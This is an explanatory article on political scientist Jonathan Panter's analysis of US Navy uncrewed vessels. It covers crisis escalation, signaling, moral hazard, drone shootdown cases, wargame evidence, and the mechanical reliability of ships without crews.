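# Jonathan Panter on unmanned naval vessels and the risks of escalation at sea

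## Who Jonathan Panter is and what the uncrewed fleet was meant to do

An uncrewed vessel is a surface ship or submarine that operates with no one aboard. In the early 2020s the US Navy planned to build many of them, some carrying missiles and others only cameras, sonar or radio receivers, and to sail them alongside its crewed warships. Jonathan Panter, an American political scientist and former naval officer, wrote four articles about that plan between 2021 and 2023, two of them with Johnathan Falcone. Panter thinks many naval officers are mostly wrong to assume that a ship without people is safer to send into a crisis because nobody dies if it sinks. He also doubts that such ships will be as cheap or as durable as the Navy hoped.

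Panter was a surface warfare officer, one of those who run the Navy's surface ships and fight from them. The Org's profile *Jonathan Panter* lists his service as October 2012 to May 2017, with deployments in support of the Sixth Fleet (Europe and Africa) and the Fifth (the Middle East). He served on an amphibious assault ship, which carries marines and their aircraft, and on a guided missile cruiser. He talks about both tours in Panter and Walsh's podcast episode *Life as a Surface Warfare Officer* (2026). After his service, he went to Columbia University for a doctorate in political science.

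In his dissertation, "The Illogic of Naval Forward Presence" (2024), Panter studied the political influences behind the Navy's commitment to forward presence, the practice of keeping warships overseas all the time to deter enemies and reassure allies. The dissertation is the subject of another podcast, Mills's *Sea Control 559*. It is closely related to his work on uncrewed vessels, though they aren't its subject. A warship on presence duty is there largely to convince other governments of something, and much of Panter's writing on uncrewed vessels concerns how removing the crew affects that message.

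Panter held the Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York research institute, in 2024–25 (CFR roster, *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*). Some out-of-date profiles still list this as his job. Evans and Panter's *Meet the New Host of Cogs of War* (2026), published on May 14 in the online magazine War on the Rocks, introduced him as host and executive editor of Cogs of War, the magazine's podcast and newsletter on defense technology. He still had the editor's title at the end of July.

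### What he wrote, and when

Panter's work on uncrewed vessels consists of four articles and a podcast:

1. December 2021, War on the Rocks. In *The Unplanned Costs of an Unmanned Fleet* (2021), Panter and Falcone asked whether taking sailors off a ship really saves money, and whether the ship then lasts in combat. Their test case was the littoral combat ship, a small warship that the Navy designed for an unusually small crew.
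2. June 2022, War on the Rocks. The question in Panter and Falcone's *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (2022) was what happens to a fleet when computers have to watch over the engines, generators and pumps that keep those same computers running.
3. Summer 2022. Samuelson, in *Sea Control 372*, interviewed both men about the drawbacks of autonomous ships, after the Navy had tried out uncrewed vessels in the Rim of the Pacific exercise.
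4. May 2023, Center for International Maritime Security. Writing alone, Panter, in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, asked whether uncrewed vessels make a crisis at sea more or less likely to turn into a war.
5. October 2023, Center for Maritime Strategy. Here the question was narrower. Panter (2023), in *Unmanned Vessels as Sensors in U.S. Naval Operations*, considered what these vessels can do as lookouts, which he regards as one of their least controversial uses.

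Falcone was a serving surface warfare officer and chief engineer of a littoral combat ship when he wrote the first two, so dealing with the lubricating oil and clogged seawater intakes they describe was part of his job.

Panter appears to have published nothing on these vessels since October 2023, though his biography in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2024) still lists the effect of unmanned systems on escalation among his research topics. But the first interviews he hosted for *Cogs of War*, according to CastFox's episode list, were about the misuse of AI, drones and synthetic biology, and about members of Congress trying to modernize the Pentagon. His published views on uncrewed vessels therefore concern the Navy's plans as they stood in 2021–2023, and he may well have changed his mind about some of them.

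### Why the Navy wanted ships without crews

Panter's October 2023 article gives two reasons the Navy wanted uncrewed ships. First, its surface fleet shrank after the Cold War while the demands on it stayed level or grew. The Navy needed more ships and could not afford them if it bought only large ones that do everything. Second, from the early 2000s China built up what planners call anti-access, area-denial forces, chiefly attack submarines and ballistic missiles that can hit ships. These threaten American vessels far from the Chinese mainland. A navy that can't safely enter an area can't control the sea there, and without that control it has trouble launching aircraft or landing troops.

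Uncrewed vessels seemed to solve both problems. Their advocates expected them to cost less than crewed ships, so the same budget would buy a bigger fleet, and a commander could send them inside missile range without risking sailors. In October 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper promised more capability "at an affordable cost in terms of both sailors and dollars," according to the Arms Control Association.

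The Department of the Navy made its official case the following March in the *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021). It said unmanned systems would outlast human operators, reduce the danger to life, free sailors from repetitive work, and form a network that keeps going when it loses some of its members. It also counted as an advantage that autonomous systems would give it "the option to take on greater operational risk." That is probably an advantage in a war, but in peacetime it is close to what worries Panter, who argued in 2023 that a state which thinks it has less to lose may send its vessels to places where it would never have sent a crew.

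These vessels serve a concept called distributed maritime operations. The Navy used to concentrate its power in groups of large ships around an aircraft carrier, and such groups are good targets for a missile force. Under this concept, it would spread many vessels, large and small, over a wide area. Some would search for the enemy, some would guard the edges, and some would shoot. A network would connect them, so that a ship could fire at a target that only a distant vessel had seen. The idea is older than the current interest in uncrewed ships. Panter and Falcone point out that the Navy designed the littoral combat ship for an earlier version, called the "Global Concept of Operations."

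A hybrid fleet mixes crewed and uncrewed vessels. The uncrewed vessels go ahead and are supposed to find or engage an enemy before it can reach the carriers and other ships with thousands of people aboard. This arrangement matters for nearly everything Panter says later, because he writes mostly about a network of vessels rather than a lone robot boat that meets a hostile warship. In that network, crewed ships depend on uncrewed ones for their picture of the battle, so a problem on one vessel can affect many others.

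Whether the hybrid fleet is a good idea is still an open question in Washington. The National Commission on the Future of the Navy planned to test it, among other ideas, against realistic budgets and how the Navy actually fights. The commission planned to hold public hearings in 2026 and make recommendations in early 2027.

### The vessels in the plan

"Unmanned surface vessel" is a loose term. Marchant (2026), in *Ships or Munitions*, complains that people use it for anything from a frigate-sized ship to an explosive boat used only once, and that this is part of why strategists can't agree on what the vessels are for. According to Panter and Falcone, the Navy's 2022 long-range shipbuilding plan concentrated on three types, with a fourth under consideration.

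The Large Unmanned Surface Vessel was meant to add missile launch tubes to the fleet, while other vessels found the targets. The National Interest's *The Navy's New Unmanned Fleet Need a Captain on Deck* (2023) describes it as roughly the size of a tugboat and says it had not yet been built. The Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel would go forward to look and listen, and would help with command and control, which means passing information and orders around the fleet. The Extra-Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle would carry equipment or weapons for use against submarines. In June 2022 it was the only one of the three the Navy had procurement money for.

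The fourth category was small craft, cheap enough that the Navy could afford to lose some ("attritable," in Navy jargon). The best-known example is the Saildrone, which Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the Persian Gulf, was testing in 2023. Small craft with light sensors can sometimes run on solar panels instead of a diesel engine, which lets them stay at sea for a long time. A line of them could watch for smugglers or help distinguish warships from nearby merchant ships.

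Panter likes this use better than most, but he thinks people oversell it, partly because a camera close to the water can't see far. At five metres above the water the horizon is about eight kilometres away, and at thirty metres it is about twenty. A bigger vessel can carry its camera higher on a taller mast, but its machinery is harder to engineer and it presents a better target. Also, if the Navy expects to lose some of these craft, it can't put its best software and hardware in them, because the enemy may recover one and take it apart.

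A modern destroyer finds its own targets and shoots at them, and for decades navies had been packing more functions into each hull. This plan reverses that by putting the missiles on the large vessels and the sensors on the medium ones. Panter and Falcone based their 2022 argument on this split, reasoning that if the sensor vessels break down first, the crews that still have missiles may feel pressure to fire while they can still find targets.

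### Remote control and autonomy

A ship with no crew aboard may be remotely operated, meaning someone ashore or on another vessel steers it over a radio or satellite link, or autonomous, meaning it chooses its own actions within its programming. The Navy uses "unmanned" for the whole range. Its 2021 framework places remote piloting near one end, human supervision in the middle and, near the other end, a surface vessel that carries out a mission by itself within a fixed area of sea.

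The two examples that come up most often in public debate are Ukraine's explosive boats and the Saildrone. The boats have repeatedly attacked Russian warships, but they are "decidedly non-autonomous," in the words of The National Interest. The Saildrone had little use in 2023 beyond identifying other ships in waters where it was not under fire. The Navy had promised that humans would control any uncrewed ship with missiles or guns, but that control requires a communications link, which a capable enemy would try to cut.

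The distinction matters to Panter because each kind of vessel gives a government different options in a crisis. Operators can turn a remotely controlled ship around. Panter uses "truly autonomous" more strictly than the Navy does, to mean a vessel that nobody can recall or redirect once it has left. Few of the Navy's planned ships would fit that description, and an adversary watching a ship approach might be unable to tell which kind it was.

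### Three terms from the study of crises

Panter defines escalation as a move from peace to war or an increase in the severity of a war already under way. Two navies shadowing each other in disputed water would move from peace to war if one opened fire, and a war already under way between them would become more severe if one used nuclear weapons.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. If two fleets can each cripple the other with an opening salvo, the situation is unstable because each admiral has a reason to shoot first, even if neither wants to fight. War at sea already tends this way. Ships carry a limited number of missiles and have great difficulty stopping incoming ones, which is why Panter sees a high premium on hitting the right targets first. But he raises a complication in a footnote to the May 2023 article. Jonathan Caverley and Peter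 Dombrowski had argued that crises are more stable when each side can tell the other's offensive weapons from its defensive ones, and that this is hard at sea because most warships do both jobs. If so, it might be easier to tell offensive from defensive vessels in a fleet where each has a single purpose, and the Navy's division of labor could make a crisis calmer.

A state signals when it tries to convince others of its intentions or its willingness to fight. Any state can make a threat or a promise, so the signals that persuade tend to involve expense or risk. A government that mobilizes its army over a border dispute spends money and risks starting a war, which gives its opponent some reason to believe it is serious.

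### The disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether taking people off ships makes war less likely. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames to study how people respond to attacks on drones, and found that the loss of a drone tends to provoke milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft or ship. A writer in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, puts him on one side of the debate and puts Panter and CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, on the other. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warned that unmanned systems could alter escalation between states and increase the risks to those states. The same writer objects that CNA's analysis was largely conceptual and not based on real cases.

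Panter said much the same about his own subject in 2023. No navy had used enough uncrewed vessels, or used them for long enough, to settle the matter, he said, and "everything remains a projection." Later work has not settled it either. CGSR (2025), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, still expected officials to have trouble anticipating escalation in the "gray zone" of hostile acts short of open war, and more trouble when uncrewed systems are involved.

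The two sides are closer on one point than the labels suggest, because Panter accepts that wrecking a drone "is not like killing people." Lin-Greenberg's result is about what a government does after losing a drone. Panter worries mostly about what happens before that, when two governments that both believe the machines are safe to risk decide where to send them, and about what else in the fleet stops working when one is lost.

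## How removing the crew changes the use of force and signaling in a crisis

Some people expect uncrewed vessels to make crises calmer because attacks on them kill no sailors. Deaths make the public want revenge and the government feel it has to hit back. Fewer people are angry when an attack destroys only a machine, so a government that would like to avoid a war can let the matter drop. Most of the evidence for this comes from aerial drones, because armed forces have flown them for decades and have only recently begun to use ships without crews.

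### Drones that did not start wars

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone, in the Persian Gulf. Relations were already tense because President Donald Trump had pulled the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran, and according to The World (2022), the incident might have started a wider war if the aircraft had not been a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, quotes Trump's explanation: "We had nobody in the drone." Trump said a crew would have made "a big, big difference." The drone had cost about $130 million, so the lack of casualties seems to have mattered to him more than the price. Still, by his own account, Trump had airstrikes ready and called them off minutes before they were due.

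On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and broke its propeller, which forced it to crash. The United States did not retaliate with force. Panter contrasts this with an incident in late 2022, when Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British surveillance plane, an RC-135. Defense officials later said the consequences could have been severe, but the plane returned home, so we can only guess how Britain would have responded if it had been shot down.

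Two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015 make a better comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Both incidents involved the same countries and the same border, although Russia may have reacted more strongly to the second partly because it followed the first. The loss of a crew does not always lead to bombing, however. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilized a large force but did not use it.

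### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg ran the same imaginary crisis seven times and changed only the aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to teams of three to five. Each team played US military planners who had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, Katunia is in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four was dead.

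None of the four drone teams recommended striking Katunia, but all three teams whose crews had died did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the three teams that chose strikes would be the three with dead crews only one time in 35. Because seven games are so few, Lin-Greenberg doesn't rest his case on statistics and relies more on what the players told each other. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one drone team agreed, while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said the gloves were off. Two of the three teams with dead crews also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

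He then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario, offering five possible responses that ranged from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to an attack on a drone than to an attack on a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued. This suggests that officers care about the attack on their people as well as about deaths.

These results are good evidence of how American officers respond to the loss of one unarmed aircraft, but weaker evidence of how other countries or elected politicians, who have to worry about voters, would respond. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if an enemy keeps shooting drones down. Some of the drone teams' plans could also have raised tensions. One team wanted fighter jets to escort the next drone and threatened force if Katunia fired again. That would have put pilots within range of the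 same missiles, so the next incident could easily have killed someone.

### Moral hazard

Panter's 2023 reply starts earlier, with the decision about where to send a vessel, and adds that ships differ from aircraft in important ways. He briefly mentions a state that sends autonomous vessels to run a blockade and dares the other side to fire first. To expand on that example, suppose a large country has blockaded an island, and the island's ally wants to get supplies through without starting a war.

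The ally would hesitate to send twenty sailors through a line of hostile warships. It is more willing to send six uncrewed supply ships, with a few small craft scouting ahead, because it can bear to lose them. This is moral hazard, or taking more risk because one expects to bear less of the loss. Panter's example is an insured person who becomes less careful. The blockading admiral now sees more vessels, closer to his ships and harbors, and some of them are mapping his defenses. He may conclude that an attack is coming.

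More evidence supports this step than the rest of Panter's reply. Lin-Greenberg cites research that found US presidents, security officials and the public more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that armed drones may make force politically easier to use because they seem low-risk. Drones can also make the other side careless. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected no retaliation were more willing to shoot a drone down, and Panter thinks the Russian pilots over the Black Sea probably made the same calculation.

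Panter and his best-known opponent, Lin-Greenberg, agree about a good deal. In a February 2026 talk reported by Vercesi (2026) in *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg said that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations but make each confrontation less likely to spread. He expects more conflicts of lower intensity. Whether that is safer depends on the size of each effect. If removing crews doubles the number of incidents and cuts the chance that each one leads to war by three quarters, the overall danger falls by about half. If incidents increase fivefold with the same cut, the danger rises by about a quarter. Nobody has measured either effect at sea. Panter also considers a route to war that the wargames left out, in which the blockading admiral fires first because of what he thinks the approaching vessels are for.

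The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 offers a little evidence on this. By September, American drone boats were operating inside Iranian waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters*. That month, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit a Saildrone on an "aggressive mission," as Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says hit U.S. sea drone in Hormuz Strait* (2026) reported. The Saildrone is a surveillance craft, so this sounds like the misreading Panter predicted. But the Guards had propaganda reasons to say it, and they also had real grounds for suspicion, because American forces had begun using drone boats as weapons by July, according to CNN's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026). And since the two countries were already at war, this doesn't show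 that the United States would have sent its boats so close in peacetime.

### A ship that cannot turn back

Panter's second point, about bargaining, draws on two theorists of war. In 1995, James Fearon asked why states fight at all when a deal would spare both sides the damage of war. Part of his answer was that each side knows its own strength and willingness to fight better than its opponent does, and has reasons to exaggerate them. In 1966, Thomas Schelling explained how a state in a nuclear crisis could make a threat believable even if carrying it out would be disastrous for everyone. The state could create a dangerous situation and then give up its own means of ending it, so that only the opponent could prevent disaster, by backing down. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.

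Panter writes that a vessel nobody can recall would be "ideal" for this. In the blockade, the ally launches its six ships and announces that it has no way to stop them. The admiral must then sink them or let them through. But if the ships have remote operators, the ally can wait to see what he does and turn them round at the last moment.

From a blockading destroyer, ships that can be recalled look the same as ships that can't. The admiral can't rely on the ally's announcement that it has no way to recall them, because an ally with a secret means of recall would say the same thing. So he may hold his position, expecting the ships to turn away, and find out too late that they can't. To prove that it has no control, the ally would have to show that no radio link exists, which is hard to do.

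All of this is deduction, because no government appears to have sent a ship it couldn't recall into a standoff, and the US Navy has promised to keep humans in control of any armed unmanned ships. The argument also has a weakness. Schelling's other example of tied hands was troops stationed in harm's way, whose deaths would leave their government little choice but to fight. An empty ship can commit its owner to sailing forward, but not to responding if it is sunk. If the admiral sinks all six, the ally is as free to do nothing as Trump was in 2019. The admiral may realize this and decide that shooting is fairly safe.

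### Why a cheap ship may be a weak signal

The same problem affects ships on forward presence duty. The National Interest argued in October 2023 that low cost and having no crew, which are advantages in battle, are a handicap in this role. Deterrence depends on convincing others that one has something at stake, and "risking an unmanned asset hardly compares to risking a destroyer and her crew."

Stationing a crewed destroyer near an ally is a costly signal. A government that intends to fight for the ally might send one, but a government that is bluffing would be more reluctant, since it might lose hundreds of sailors in a war it never meant to fight. The destroyer's presence is therefore some evidence that the government intends to fight. Either government would be willing to send an uncrewed boat worth $1.5 million, so an observer learns very little from seeing one. Judging by the Global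 Hawk, a more expensive machine may not be a much stronger signal.

The National Interest allows one exception. Large and medium uncrewed vessels, if they ever work, could add to the missiles a fleet can fire, and an enemy might then take them seriously because of the damage they could do. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, made a related argument about aircraft in 2020. She argued that a drone that can watch a target for a long time and then hit it precisely makes punishment more certain, which can make a threat more believable even though no pilot is at risk. Panter answers that most of the vessels closest to service in 2023 could watch but not shoot, so they would do little to make threats credible. That answer was fair at the time but is weaker now that the United States has used explosive boats in combat. *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?*, a 2024 article in the Naval War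 College Review, agrees with Panter at least that uncrewed vessels differ from crewed ones in ways that affect diplomacy and signaling.

### Orders, hidden crews and faults

Suppose that on the second night one of the supply ships turns sharply toward a blockading destroyer. Someone may have ordered the turn, the ship's software may have been avoiding a fishing boat, or a sensor may have failed. The more a vessel acts by itself, the easier it is to trace its behavior to its programming, and the harder it is to tell whether any human wanted it to act that way on a given occasion. Panter calls this the autonomy/intent paradox. The ally says the turn was an accident, but it would say the same if the turn had been deliberate. The problem isn't new, since captains of crewed ships also make mistakes and exceed their orders, but the destroyer's crew can at least radio a captain and ask what he is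 doing.

The destroyer's captain could fire on a ship he believes is empty and kill three technicians who were aboard to look after the engines. Panter raises this possibility because the Navy said in 2021 that its large uncrewed vessel would need a small crew for several years, and he thinks partial crewing could last for decades. The captain would say he didn't know anyone was aboard, but Lin-Greenberg's survey suggests that this excuse might not help much even if the technicians survived, since the officers wanted a stronger response whenever there had been a person in the aircraft. The ally could announce which of its ships have people on them, but the admiral might not believe it, because the ally could also protect an empty ship by saying it was crewed. The premise about small crews is well founded, but there is no known case of an attacker making this mistake.

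Another of the ships goes silent forty miles short of the blockade. Its generator may have failed, or someone may have hacked it. An aerial drone returns to base within hours and technicians can examine it there, but a ship may be at sea for weeks with nobody aboard to inspect it. The ally has to decide from a distance whether the ship broke down or a war is starting, and how sure it needs to be before it responds. The decision is harder if the ship shares a network with the rest of the fleet, because a hacker might have got into other vessels too.

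Something like this happened on September 8, 2026, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "trapped" a Dive-LD, an American underwater drone about 19 feet long, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, reported that the Pentagon said a drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier but did not address the claim of capture. Reuters could not verify the Iranian account. Two days later the Guards said they had hit the Saildrone. Barrett (2026), in *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, reported that an American official denied that the Guards' video showed a Saildrone in flames. If the vessels had carried crews, survivors, prisoners or funerals would have settled at least some of these disputes.

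Panter treats this uncertainty as a danger, because a government might mistake a fault for an attack. It may have been useful in the Dive-LD case, because a government that can blame a malfunction doesn't have to respond. Lin-Greenberg lists the ease of disowning a lost drone as one reason for restraint. The uncertainty is probably more dangerous early in a crisis, when each side is watching for the first shot, than it was six months into a war.

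### What happened when navies seized uncrewed vessels

An uncrewed vessel is easy to steal, and the law protecting it is unclear. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, so a state can argue that a vessel with neither lacks a warship's immunity from seizure. Baker's *Caught in the Undertow* (2025) suggests that such friction with maritime law could contribute to unpredictable escalation.

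So far, seizures of unmanned vessels in peacetime have not led to shooting. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the US survey ship that had launched it was nearby. The United States protested, and China returned the glider within a week. In late August 2022 an Iranian support ship began towing away a Saildrone in the Gulf, and a few days later an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* reports that Iran released the first after pressure from US Navy forces and the other two the next day. These cases support Lin-Greenberg, though in 2022 the Navy recovered its boats by sending crewed forces to confront Iranian ships, which brought armed sailors from two hostile countries close together.

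The outcome was different in September 2026, when small Iranian boats tried to take another Saildrone, about 25 feet long, and American forces destroyed two of the boats (Toropin 2026, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*). Iranian state media had reported the day before that two fishing boats had been attacked off the southern coast and that several fishermen were missing. If these were the same boats, the United States probably killed people to keep a drone whose technology it had long described as commercially available and not sensitive.

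The wargames tested how Americans would respond to losing a drone, and the players usually did very little. They did not test a situation like the one in September, when the Americans still had the drone and were defending it, and the people in danger were Iranian. Iran could have found the deaths of its fishermen as hard to ignore as Americans would find the deaths of a crew. The two countries had already been fighting for more than six months, so the incident hardly counts as escalation, and American commanders might have been more patient in peacetime, as they were in 2022. Iran remained interested in American boats, and in early December the Guards claimed another, a Corsair they valued at more than $1.5 million, according to Press TV's *'Intelligence superiority'* (2026), an Iranian state media report.

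## How breakdowns and lost sensors could push commanders to fire first

Panter thinks the worst danger arises when a fault in one uncrewed vessel, or an attack on it, affects many others in the fleet. He doesn't expect the loss of a single drone to start a war. Panter and Falcone set out the main version of this argument in June 2022. They argue that breakdowns in equipment such as generators and pumps could lead an admiral to fire early because he expects to lose nearly all his sensors within a month. Some evidence supports the engineering claims, but the claim about how the admiral would react is mostly deduction.

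### Computers that depend on the machines they monitor

On a crewed warship, sailors watch the engines, generators and pumps around the clock. On an uncrewed ship, computers do this, and they depend on the same machinery for electricity and cooling. If a cooling pump begins to wear out, the room that holds the network equipment can warm up, causing some of the equipment to lose data or shut down. The computers then have less information about the pump and the generator, so the next fault can get worse before they detect it. This is the feedback loop in the article's title, and it can start without a cyberattack.

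Much of the work sailors do to prevent breakdowns is routine. Panter and Falcone expected uncrewed ships to rely on diesel generators, because sun and wind are unreliable and turbines need too much maintenance. A sailor who checks a diesel every day may hear an odd noise, or notice a little water in the lubricating oil while the reading is still within limits. Ships also draw in cooling water through openings in the hull, which sea life tends to clog in warm or coastal waters. A sailor who sees the pressure change can clean them out. If rough weather shakes a circuit card loose, a sailor can push it back in.

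Secure radio communications need encryption keys that expire, and a power interruption can mean loading a new one. If the key doesn't load properly, technicians have to fix the problem remotely, possibly over the link that has just failed. An unreliable generator can therefore cut a ship off from people who might have helped fix it.

Panter and Falcone open with the Mayflower, IBM's autonomous research ship, which crossed the Atlantic in June 2022. Its sensors and software worked flawlessly over 3,500 miles, but it had electrical power problems, and a broken metal coupling on the generator had ended an earlier attempt. People ashore spotted both problems in time. One small research ship isn't enough to establish a failure rate, but the Mayflower illustrates how hardware can fail even when the software works well.

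Crewed warships have the same loops, since their computers also need power and cooling, but someone aboard can break the loop by repairing equipment or replacing a filter.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

Better software can take over much of the monitoring if it has the right sensors. NCMS's *Autonomous Vessel Energy and Readiness Management* (2023) examined Sea Hunter, one of the Navy's experimental medium vessels, and listed 150 ways one of its diesel generators could fail. Existing sensors gave useful warning of nine of these, and of 40 of the 261 possible failures in the seawater system. Across the generator, seawater system, main engine and fuel system, existing sensors covered about 12 percent of possible failures, and 107 more sensors would have raised that to about 74 percent. One proposed sensor would monitor the quality of the generator's lubricating oil, roughly replacing the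 sailor who notices water in it.

The study concluded that Sea Hunter, as equipped, could not support the 90-day missions the Navy expected of it. This strongly supports Panter and Falcone, but the engineers worked from equipment manuals because they lacked the official list of Sea Hunter's sensors, so the ship may have had more than they assumed. The company that did the analysis was also demonstrating monitoring software that it wanted the Navy to adopt. Even so, the proposed repairs would happen in port. With better warning, a ship can shut down a failing pump, switch to a spare or head home early, but nobody is aboard to replace a worn bearing.

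Unmanned ships usually rely on backup equipment because no one is aboard to make repairs. If one generator has an 80 percent chance of lasting through a mission, the chance that at least one of two will last is 96 percent, provided they fail independently. But dirty fuel or a clogged intake can stop both, and after the first failure the ship has no spare.

### The trials of Defiant

The best test so far is USX-1 Defiant, a 180-foot ship that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) designed never to carry people. It has no bunks, galley or passageways, and its designers had to assume from the start that a mechanic would never come. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running account of the trials, gives the goal as up to a year at sea without human intervention and calls reliability without people aboard "the new hardest problem."

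Defiant left Washington State on September 4, 2025, and sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme, California, in five days. There, with nobody aboard, it took on water in place of fuel through a refueling hose. Refueling without a crew matters for long missions because the ship's range, which Naval Technology gives as 7,000 nautical miles, would last about a month at the average speed of that first passage. Defiant then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of September.

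Engineers spent the winter making changes "to improve reliability and robustness," and the ship was back on the water in February 2026. In late March it was still in acceptance trials of its navigation and machinery-control software. Before the trials, a manager at Serco, which developed the ship, told TWZ (2025) that a long endurance trial would follow if everything went well. As of late November 2026, DARPA's account had no entry after March and no long-endurance result.

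Defiant has shown that a ship with no crew can cross several days of open ocean, but five days is less than 2 percent of a year. Work since then has concentrated on power, which worried Panter and Falcone more than any other part of the ship. In May 2026, Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core* (2026) reported plans to test four low-maintenance generators aboard, which could sit in different parts of the ship so that one accident is less likely to stop them all. In November, the boat company Arc announced it would supply the ship's power management and electrical systems. According to the company's release in Seapower, *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), these systems are meant to diagnose and recover from faults by themselves and to restart high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to take a technician. Neither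 company said that the original equipment had failed, and an experimental ship is a natural place to try new equipment. Arc gives the ship's endurance as up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's figure.

The Navy's tests of its next medium vessels are also short. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) gives the requirement as 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, which takes 100 hours. Schuler (2026) reported in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* that one contender, Saronic's Marauder, went through more than 140 test scenarios. The number of scenarios does not show how long the vessel's pumps will last.

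A 100-hour voyage is too short to show whether a design is reliable. Suppose one design has a 90 percent chance of getting through any given week without a disabling fault, and a better one has a 98 percent chance. The worse ship would still finish a 100-hour voyage 94 percent of the time. If seven such ships set out, the chance that all seven arrived would be nearly two in three, and the Navy might conclude that the design was reliable. The difference would be clear over 90 days, when the worse ship would have about a one in four chance of lasting and the better ship about three in four.

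Panter and Falcone's premise has held up reasonably well, in that no published trial refutes it, but it may not hold for much longer. If Defiant or one of its successors spends three months at sea without help, much of the argument below will no longer be convincing.

### Why uncrewed ships might drop out first

Warships operate together, so each must report to its superiors any equipment fault, such as a broken pump, that affects what it can do. A radio report gives an enemy a chance to locate the ship. A crew can sometimes fix the fault and avoid sending a report. An uncrewed vessel has fewer ways to fix it, and it also has to exchange messages with the people who supervise it. Panter and Falcone conclude that an uncrewed ship will either break down or give away its position sooner than a crewed one, even if both have identical equipment and identical faults.

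Crewed ships escorting an unmanned vessel need to be close enough to repair it if it starts to fail, or sink it before an enemy can study it, but far enough away that its radio signals don't reveal their position.

Onboard diagnosis could reduce radio traffic, because a vessel that can handle small faults by itself doesn't have to transmit a stream of engine readings. But a scout is of little use unless it sends back what it finds, so better engineering can't eliminate the need to transmit.

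### Losing sight before losing firepower

Uncrewed vessels would do much of the searching, and crewed ships would carry most of the missiles. If the uncrewed vessels drop out first, the fleet loses its ability to search faster than its ability to fire.

In an invented example, a fleet starts with 10 sensor vessels and 5 missile ships. Each week 90 percent of the sensor vessels and 98 percent of the missile ships keep working, and nobody repairs or replaces the rest. These percentages are averages over many such fleets.

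| Weeks at sea | Sensor vessels | Missile ships | Sensor vessels per missile ship |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

After five weeks, the fleet has lost about 41 percent of its sensor vessels but only about 10 percent of its missile ships. The real decline might be more sudden. Panter and Falcone point out that vessels with the same parts can share a flaw, so several might fail in one week.

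Suppose the fleet is in a standoff. In the first week, the admiral has a fairly good idea where the enemy's ships are, but he expects to know much less by the fifth. If he also thinks war is coming anyway, he has a reason to recommend fighting now. He could instead send crewed destroyers forward to scout, but that would put hundreds of sailors within range of enemy missiles.

A commander may also start a war without planning to. Commanders feel vulnerable when their fleet can't see well, and Panter and Falcone expect them to shoot sooner in self-defense when a situation is ambiguous. This seems more likely than a deliberate first strike, since it takes only one captain with an unidentified aircraft coming toward him and no scout to send.

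Once a war has begun, the same shortage can lead an admiral to waste missiles. In the first week he might send a scout to find out whether a distant radar contact is a destroyer or a tanker. By the fifth week he may have no scout to spare, and he knows he could lose the contact, so he fires. If it was a tanker, he has used missiles that he can't easily replace at sea.

Aircraft, aerial drones and satellites can change the result a great deal. By the fifth week of the example, the fleet has lost about four vessels' worth of sensing. Replacing half of that with other sensors raises the ratio from 1.3 to 1.8. Replacing all of it raises the ratio to 2.2, slightly better than at the start, because a few missile ships have dropped out. Panter and Falcone accept that such replacements exist but warn that the rest of the armed forces will want them too. The admiral might therefore get them in a quiet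 month and lose them in the first days of a war.

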